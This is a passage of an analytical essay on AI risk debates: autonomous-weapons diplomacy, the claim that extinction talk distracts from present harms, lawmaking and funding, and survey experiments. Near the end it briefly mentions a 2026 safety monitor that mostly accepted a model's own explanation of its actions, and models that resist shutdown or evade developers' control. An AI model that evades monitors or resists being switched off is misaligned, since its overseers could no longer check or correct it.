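Even if "the West" includes all of Europe, it has only about 50 states, so well over 100 of the 164 votes in favour in 2025 must have come from elsewhere. The disarmament committee's vote that year was smaller, with 156 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). It rose again in October 2026, to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

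The states that resisted the resolutions include both Western and non-Western countries. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, when China, Iran, Israel, Turkey, Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states also abstained. Many of these countries make advanced weapons or border Russia, which probably explains their votes better than their culture does.

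These votes also committed governments to very little. The 2025 resolution asked a group of experts in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", so a state could support it and still oppose a ban.

### Geneva, November 2026

Kritski and Almeida (2026) report in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a ban on killer robots around the beginning of July 2026. He had hoped for a binding agreement that year. The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

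In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the member states agreed on a text that defined the weapons. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the subject and wants a treaty, named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading the push for negotiations, and the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents.

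For the November conference, seven states proposed negotiating a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The United States proposed five years of talks about voluntary guidelines.

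Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. The account is partisan, since Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, but its main points match other reporters' findings. The treaty's supporters first gave up the word "protocol" for "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained an instruction to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

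The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Supporters could also leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this. The countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably not join such a treaty.

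### Did the film robot help?

Solovyeva and Hynek, who do not oppose a ban, blame part of the failure on the campaign's methods. Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers won treaties in much less than a decade by attaching a strong stigma to the weapon. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that this worked because those weapons were easy to define. Autonomous weapons are much harder to define, and campaigners got round this by drawing on science fiction. This brought them publicity and allies, but it gave the public a distorted idea of the weapons and made the campaign easier for opponents to dismiss. Solovyeva and Hynek call this "over-securitization", here meaning making a threat seem larger without bringing a ban closer. They suggest a calmer debate among experts and more modest aims.

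The term "autonomous weapon" is hard to define. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, note that it can cover anything from drones to computer viruses, and that weapons entirely beyond human control are still mostly a conceptual possibility. A government can take advantage of this by defining the term narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop the weapon after launch and that it would learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to weapons like that would barely restrict China.

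Film imagery can't explain most of the deadlock. In Løvold's account, the diplomats argued over the words "negotiate" and "protocol", a dispute that didn't depend on films like *The Terminator*. Russia and the United States expect these weapons to be useful in war, whereas blinding lasers were of little importance to any army. Some of the campaign's imagery also shows machines obeying people rather than rebelling. In *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute released in 2017, palm-sized drones murder students and politicians, as the people who launched them intended.

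Research on public opinion gives the campaigners some support. In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the keenest viewers, the link was stronger when people were asked to think about popular culture before giving their views. People choose which films to watch, so this doesn't prove that the films changed anyone's mind, but it is evidence against the idea that such imagery turns the public away from the cause.

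Fear can also work against a ban. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so. They were also much more supportive when the weapons would protect American troops. A frightening picture of the weapons may therefore lead some people to support a ban and others to want to build them first. Both studies surveyed only Americans, so they can't show how people in Cairo or Islamabad respond to the imagery.

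### What the governments were afraid of

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America called for a ban on autonomous weapons earlier and in larger numbers than Western ones, some of them years before the Libyan case. This refutes one broad version of the "Western concern" claim, that only Westerners worry about machines that kill. Their votes are weaker evidence of fear than private opinions would be, because a state that can't afford a weapon has good reason to want it outlawed. Even Pakistan, which has a large army, may have this motive, because its rival India is richer.

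The record contains almost nothing about the killer-robots story. A government can want a soldier to approve each strike without expecting any machine to form goals of its own. Kritski, of the University of São Paulo, and Almeida, a Brazilian computer scientist, argue for fear as a spur to regulation, since fear of nuclear war helped build support for arms control. But they say they are worried about how people will use AI, and that their concern has nothing to do with "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". ABC News reports that Pope Leo XIV and many campaigners have presented autonomous weapons as an existential matter. However, "existential" need not refer to extinction.

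On the same day as the 2025 resolution, the Assembly also voted on a subject more closely related to human extinction. It voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The nine opponents included Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States. A program that mistook a flock of birds for a missile could help start a nuclear war without having any goals of its own. Some of the 118 governments may well have had human extinction in mind when they voted, but as the result of a war between states rather than a revolt by machines.

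## The argument that the story distracts from present harms

The governments that voted on autonomous weapons were thinking of machines that armies can already buy. Critics of the killer-robots story want similar attention for the AI that police, employers and hospitals already use. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched. They suspected him of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop more than a year earlier. Investigators had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photo as a possible match. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photos. When a detective showed Williams the still, Williams held it beside his face to show that it was someone else. The police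 held him for about 30 hours.

Prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

According to the distraction argument, talk of human extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from harms like this one. To establish that, critics need to show that present harms would have received more attention if people had talked less about extinction. Evidence that those harms were neglected isn't enough. Williams's case doesn't show this. Few politicians were discussing extinction from AI when Detroit's police began using the software, and the city tightened its rules a year after the public statement on extinction, when such talk was much more common. However, this is weak evidence either way because it comes from only one city.

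### The critics' case

In June 2023, four weeks after the heads of the leading laboratories signed that statement, *Nature* published the editorial that Price later replied to. It urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its closing judgement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial's two reasons. The first is that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race for them, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks.

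Gebru made a version of this argument about liability in her October 2026 interview with Democracy Now! She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and that they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Williams could sue Detroit because the arrest had already happened, but nobody can sue over a future extinction. A company that gets regulators to focus on extinction is therefore directing their attention to a harm for which it owes no damages.

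Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, list many more present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These include discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing junk science that directs regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They call machine takeover a fantasy partly because they liken language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. That comparison is outdated, since models now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Wage theft, however, is equally harmful whether or not a model can reason.

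Other critics include environmental damage among the present harms. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter cite an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. They say that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects now.

*AI and the falling sky* (2024), by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, is one of the fullest academic statements of this argument. It opens with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head. The hare thinks the earth is ending and starts a stampede, but a lion calms the animals before they all run into the sea. Jecker and colleagues argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it more weight than the evidence supports. They also see a conflict of interest when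 executives who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics, and note that such conflicts can bias people without their knowledge.

Critics think people overlook harms such as biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of artists, misinformation and loss of privacy. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. In 2023 an American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

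Jecker and colleagues have much better evidence for the harms than for the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from them. They cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 69 percent worried that AI tools encourage reliance on patterns without understanding, and 58 percent that they can entrench bias. But the poll was about AI in science, so it couldn't show how much anyone worried about extinction. Jecker and colleagues also assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes are at least as likely as AI to threaten human survival. Ord's estimates, which may not be reliable, rate AI as the more likely threat. Jecker and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than *Nature* or Bender and Hanna do, calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other dangers.

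The obvious response to all these critics is that governments can deal with both existential risk and present harms. Flux accepts this in theory but objects that money and attention are limited in practice.

### Shares and totals

Suppose a legislature held ten hearings on AI last year, all about present harms, and fifteen this year, four of them about extinction. The number of hearings on present harms rose from ten to eleven, but their share fell from 100 percent to 73 percent. A critic who looks at the share will see distraction, but a defender can reply that the number rose. The defender is right if interest in extinction led to the extra hearings. If the legislature would have held fifteen anyway, the four on extinction took the place of four on other subjects.

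Swoboda and colleagues try to settle such questions by breaking the argument into parts. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate public policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

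A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, the paper examines whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported but allows that there may be some distraction in practice.

One co-author, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion. Most of the evidence is public, so the affiliation is a reason to check it rather than dismiss it. A bigger limitation is that the evidence ends in 2024. Combining the four effects into one premise also makes the distraction argument look easier to refute than it is, because a single effect could cause some distraction.

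### Did fear bring in the money?

Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investors and that the investment then alarmed people.

That explains 2023 well, but the critics' case is stronger over a longer period. Seymour points out in Jacobin that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The founders reasoned that if careful people didn't build the technology, careless ones would. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where he and his colleagues reasoned in much the same way. Two of the world's most heavily funded AI companies therefore exist partly because their founders took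 the danger seriously. Other people might have raised the money anyway, since Google already had the researchers and computers, but the story helped to start the race that *Nature* complained about.

Marcus goes further and says, without giving figures, that venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. Lennard, in an article critical of the executives, concedes that AI stocks fell in September 2026 during the latest round of warnings. A few days of share prices are weak evidence of what influences investors, but they hardly support Marcus's claim.

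Even if fear did increase investment, the money wouldn't necessarily divert attention from present harms. It would be more likely to add to them, by paying for more data centres and for products that companies release before they are ready. That is a serious objection, but it is separate from the argument that the story distracts people.

Research grants are a more direct test, because money spent on one kind of work can't be spent on the other. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have received "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars" by now, again without a source. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical safety research. That October, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years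 on subjects such as democracy, education and work. At $100 million a year, it is large by the standards of either field. Warnings of extinction have not stopped these foundations from funding work on present concerns. They are mostly not the donors who fund work on extinction, so the money for one kind of work was never likely to go to the other.

Some research on present harms has lost funding, but not to make room for research on extinction. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities under the Trump administration. Two months earlier, Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

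Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why effective altruists would still pay for anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". They count GiveWell among the organisations that promote effective altruism and longtermism, but GiveWell is best known for directing donations to malaria nets and medicines. Their stronger evidence is that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, accepts that his view can favour moving resources from the global poor to preventing extinction. That is a real trade-off, but the resources would come from work on problems like malaria rather than work on biased software.

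### Who gets invited

Technology executives have great influence over AI policy. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, a transcript published by Goodman (2026), begins with a White House ceremony on 29 September 2026, where Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and others signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump. Six days earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Voluntary standards are close to the self-policing that Gebru objects to, and few people who have lost a job or been refused a loan because of software get to speak to officials at that level.

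It is less clear that the killer-robots story got the executives invited. Swoboda and colleagues attribute executives' prominence to their wealth and power. They note that tobacco and energy companies also had great influence over policy, even though they usually played down the risks of their products. Trump's remarks at the ceremony are consistent with this explanation. He talked about America's lead and an industry that might become bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and praised the executives as brilliant.

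The comparison with tobacco has a weakness, though. Cigarette makers played down the harm from cigarettes people were already smoking. An AI executive can likewise play down the faults of a model on sale while warning about one that doesn't exist yet, but the warning doesn't resemble what the tobacco companies did.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames journalists and politicians for letting the industry set the terms of debate. After Coxon's resignation, interviewers mostly assumed that the people who build AI know best how it will affect the world. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how governments, armies and markets would respond to it. But that difference is also a reason to question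 the industry's optimistic claims, including that AI will cure diseases and replace most office work.

### What companies talk about

The evidence that companies frame discussion around future risks is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point to February 2024, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts discouraged staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a company trying to draw attention to those risks. Two incidents can't show how companies usually talk, and the second is about what employees could say in private.

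Advertising is a better guide to what companies want customers to think about. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, describes a study of more than seventy television commercials for AI in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Common themes included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and commercials showed AI organising book clubs, writing children's fan letters and helping with eulogies. Like Seymour, Serazio thinks warnings of extinction also help to sell the product. But the commercials are cheerful, so if the companies are distracting the public from wrongful arrests, they probably do it more by promoting convenience than by raising fears.

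### What lawmakers passed

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on the example of California when discussing the fourth effect. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues also mention President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses.

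That evidence is out of date. In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter version of the bill he had vetoed, and New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. All three states have also passed laws on present harms.

| State | Law on severe risks from the most capable models | Law on a present harm |
|---|---|---|
| California | Signed September 2025: developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Signed October 2025: companion chatbots need a procedure for users who talk of suicide |
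| New York | Signed December 2025: safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025: advertisers must disclose performers made with AI |
| Illinois | Signed July 2026: adds yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed August 2024, in force January 2026: employers may not use AI that discriminates |

Congress acted on a present harm first. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The laws in the middle column are only partly about the killer-robots story. California's law covers models that evade their developers' control, but also models that help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

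The table can't show what these legislatures would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the critics have some good counter-examples. Two weeks after signing the law on catastrophic risks, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. He called its rules too broad, and business groups had campaigned against it. That year Colorado also postponed its law against discriminatory algorithms after companies complained about the cost.

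The European Union's timetable looks even more like what the critics feared. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and an accompanying code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them. Three months later, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants and judging borrowers, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards weren't ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Efforts to address present harms suffered setbacks in all three places, but the cost to companies explains this much better than fear of extinction.

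### Who lobbies for what

If executives spread the story to capture regulation, their companies should support the laws it inspires. Some do. Anthropic endorsed California's law, and in early 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Others in the industry have spent much more on the opposite side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state-by-state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law.

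The content of the laws also doesn't fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture, in which a regulator imposes costs that established companies can afford but newcomers can't. The licensing agency that Altman proposed to the US Senate in May 2023 might have done that. But the main duties in California's law apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they cover OpenAI and Google but not a start-up.

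Altman's behaviour that month also supports Gebru's argument. Flux points out that Altman, who signed the statement on extinction, also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. He asked for regulation in general but resisted the law under discussion, which could mean he was using the distant danger to avoid nearer obligations. He may also have believed that the European law was badly written, and he withdrew the threat within days.

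In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would have threatened laws on bias and deepfakes as well as any on catastrophic risk, and both people focused on present harms and people focused on existential risk campaigned against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower development of AI. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She argued that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. But the timing could also count against her argument. If opposition to data centres was growing more than three years after the statement on extinction, all the talk of extinction in between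 had not prevented it.

Scott Alexander answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He separates the accusations that the companies are advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, or trying to get rivals banned, and considers all three clearly false. His first reason is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely. By contrast, LeCun, the best-known doubter, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

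Alexander's second reason is that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. At OpenAI in 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that the leading laboratories form a coalition to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

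This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the fear to sell chatbots. But Lennard's and Serazio's arguments don't depend on an accusation about motives. Hedley's story even supports part of Seymour's case, since the fear inside OpenAI was sincere and the race went ahead anyway.

Alexander also says that such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product lethal invites lawsuits and laws like the pause that Sanders promised after Coxon's posts. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' support for a slowdown amounts to collusion between competitors, according to the Associated Press. A cynical executive would want to avoid being sued. However, the subscribers argue that companies gain, and customers lose, when rivals agree to hold back. If the subscribers are right, a slowdown could benefit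 the companies.

### One remedy for two dangers

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the split between people focused on present harms and those focused on future ones was a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected. For example, a method that reveals why a program reached its decision would help someone who was refused a loan to appeal, and could also help engineers notice that a powerful system was pursuing the wrong goal.

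Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), ask people to separate the assessment of a risk from its politics. Whether executives benefit from talk of extinction is a political question, and the answer doesn't change the probability of extinction. They warn that if the short-term and long-term camps keep fighting, governments may manage neither kind of risk.

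The two kinds of harm also share causes. Detroit's police treated the software's suggestion as independent evidence, and the contractor seemed to confirm it but had only looked at the same video. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor failed in a comparable way in 2026, when it mostly accepted a model's written explanation of the model's actions. In both cases, a check that didn't depend on the machine's own output would have helped. Outside testing, a duty to report accidents and clear liability would also help with both kinds of harm.

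*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) likewise argues that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Ashby's *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* calls for international bodies to address both kinds of risk. Her examples of near-term risks include deepfakes, most of which are nonconsensual pornographic images of women. She complains that rich countries dominate most meetings about AI, and suggests that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly Southern states, should give its members a say.

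A related proposal is to make society harder to damage, whatever the cause. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people have neglected resilience more than any other defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from criminal gangs, faulty updates and misaligned models, so its managers don't have to decide which of these threats are real. Jecker and colleagues similarly argue that international solidarity and stronger shared institutions could reduce several large risks at once.

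Resilience works best against partial disasters, such as an attack on one country's power grid. If a machine could overpower everyone who tried to stop it, as the killer-robots story supposes, a hospital's paper records would make no difference, and only the precautions that people took before building it would help.

### Where the two still compete

The two problems share some causes, but they aren't identical. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of data. Someone worried about present harms might put the most effort into removing biased and abusive material from a model's training text. Someone worried about extinction might consider that almost useless, since a model can be fair to job applicants and still resist being switched off. A laboratory with a fixed number of engineers has to choose how many to assign to each problem.

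Open models are a harder case. When a company publishes a model's internal settings, researchers anywhere can test it for bias, and a hospital in Nairobi can adapt it without depending on a supplier in California. But the company can't withdraw the model if it later proves dangerous. Restricting publication would reduce that risk but increase the concentration of power that many AI ethicists worry about. Closely monitoring users might catch someone designing a virus, but it would also leave everyone else with less privacy.

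Slowing AI down would have drawbacks and benefits for the people affected now. Jecker and colleagues point out that a pause could delay treatments, and mention halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI. But a pause would also mean fewer new data centres, which is what many local campaigners want.

The story can also do harm through the race between countries to build AI. If politicians believe that superintelligence is close and that China might build it first, they may see rules on bias or privacy as delays they can't risk. Flux and *Nature* both gave this warning in 2023. It doesn't apply to everyone who tells the story, since many want an international agreement to slow down, but they can't control whether a government acts on that proposal or only on the claim that superintelligence is close.

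The clearest documented case of a trade-off comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, especially those to national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept some work on present harms, such as the use of AI to make images of child abuse. Ministers were thinking more about security and crime than about machines turning on people, so the killer-robots story was at most one influence on the decision. Even so, a public body with a fixed budget openly put severe risks ahead of bias.

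## What happens to concern about present harms when people hear of extinction

A public institute with a fixed budget has less to spend on bias if it spends more on bioweapons, but people's worry may not be limited in the same way. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone might stop thinking about wrongful arrests, or might grow more suspicious of AI in general and worry more about both. Critics assume the first when they apply the distraction argument to the public. Political scientists have now tested this, though only over the few minutes it takes to fill in a questionnaire.

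### What experts assumed about the public

Experts held the critics' view well before anyone tested it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, literature, social science and other fields in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. Many brought up science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. They thought that both stories of doom and stories in which AI solves every problem distract and mislead the public. One said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies". Another called the fear of robots a preoccupation of Western Europeans and their descendants, and said that people in Japan don't feel it. Surveys of Japanese attitudes give little support to that claim about Japan.

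Chubb and colleagues say that they recorded what experts believed and did not measure any effect on the public. They also asked directly which stories were dominant and which were missing, a question that invites complaints about the dominant ones. Some of the answers even suggest that people do think about present harms, since participants expected surveillance and privacy to be at the front of people's minds when they think about AI. The criticism that the stories mislead also rested partly on a belief that human-level AI was science fiction, which was much easier to hold in 2020 than it is now.

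### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays volunteers to take part in research. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

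Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

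Participants in Study 1 then rated statements about AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance of an outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant the outcome would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

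The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 they could expect three or four false positives even if no headline had an effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
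|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
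| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines did make participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven figures for immediate harm are positive, whereas most should be negative if the distraction argument were right about individuals. Only one of the six is statistically reliable after the adjustment, so this is weak evidence that talk of extinction raises concern about present harms. It is much better evidence that any reduction in that concern is small or rare.

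Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. That goes a little beyond the ratings, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still be terrified of it. Participants also gave existential risks, immediate risks and benefits roughly equal scores for impact. Read literally, those scores would make a catastrophe for humanity about as significant as biased software, so the scale probably doesn't measure differences in size very well.

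### The drop in Study 2

The impact scale also produced the one result that favours the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The p-value was below 0.005 before the adjustment and 0.051 after it, which is just above the conventional 0.05 threshold and doesn't rule out a real effect.

Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check whether the earlier results would replicate, and this one didn't. The rating rose by 0.11, which is well within the range of chance. Based on rough margins of error estimated from the published p-values, Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, and Study 2 with a fall of roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Those ranges barely overlap, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference very well.

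The two studies differed in their participants and questionnaires, though. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could not have reproduced a drop that came mainly from Britain. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can check where the drop came from. In Study 2 each person rated one statement of each kind, while in Study 3 everyone, including the control group, rated all of them. By the end, the control group had also spent some time thinking about catastrophe, which could have hidden a difference.

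If the drop was real, the most likely reason is that present harms seem smaller next to extinction. Someone who has just read about an earthquake may call a burst pipe minor and still be just as willing to pay a plumber. The likelihood ratings in Study 2 fit this explanation, since they rose, if anything. But critics could fairly say that this contrast is what they meant. Whittaker's complaint was that people treat other people's injuries as unimportant until a threat reaches the privileged, and a lower impact rating is at least a mild version of that. The effect would still be small, equivalent to two in five people lowering their rating by one point and the other three not changing theirs.

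### What the experiments could not test

Critics usually have years of news coverage in mind, and five headlines are very little by comparison. The control group had also lived through a year of warnings before the first experiment began. If those warnings had already reduced people's concern about bias, they would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not show the effect.

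Short texts often have little effect on readers. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did have some effect, since they shifted beliefs about catastrophe.

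A longer treatment can have a larger effect. At a Harvard event in March 2026, attendees listened to about an hour of argument and discussion about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent among the 89 people who answered both surveys. It rose by 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, none of whom lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the speaker, Nate Soares, was one of the paper's two authors. The survey also didn't ask about present harms. Such a question would have given some evidence on whether hearing about extinction distracts people from those harms, and organisers of similar events could easily include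 one.

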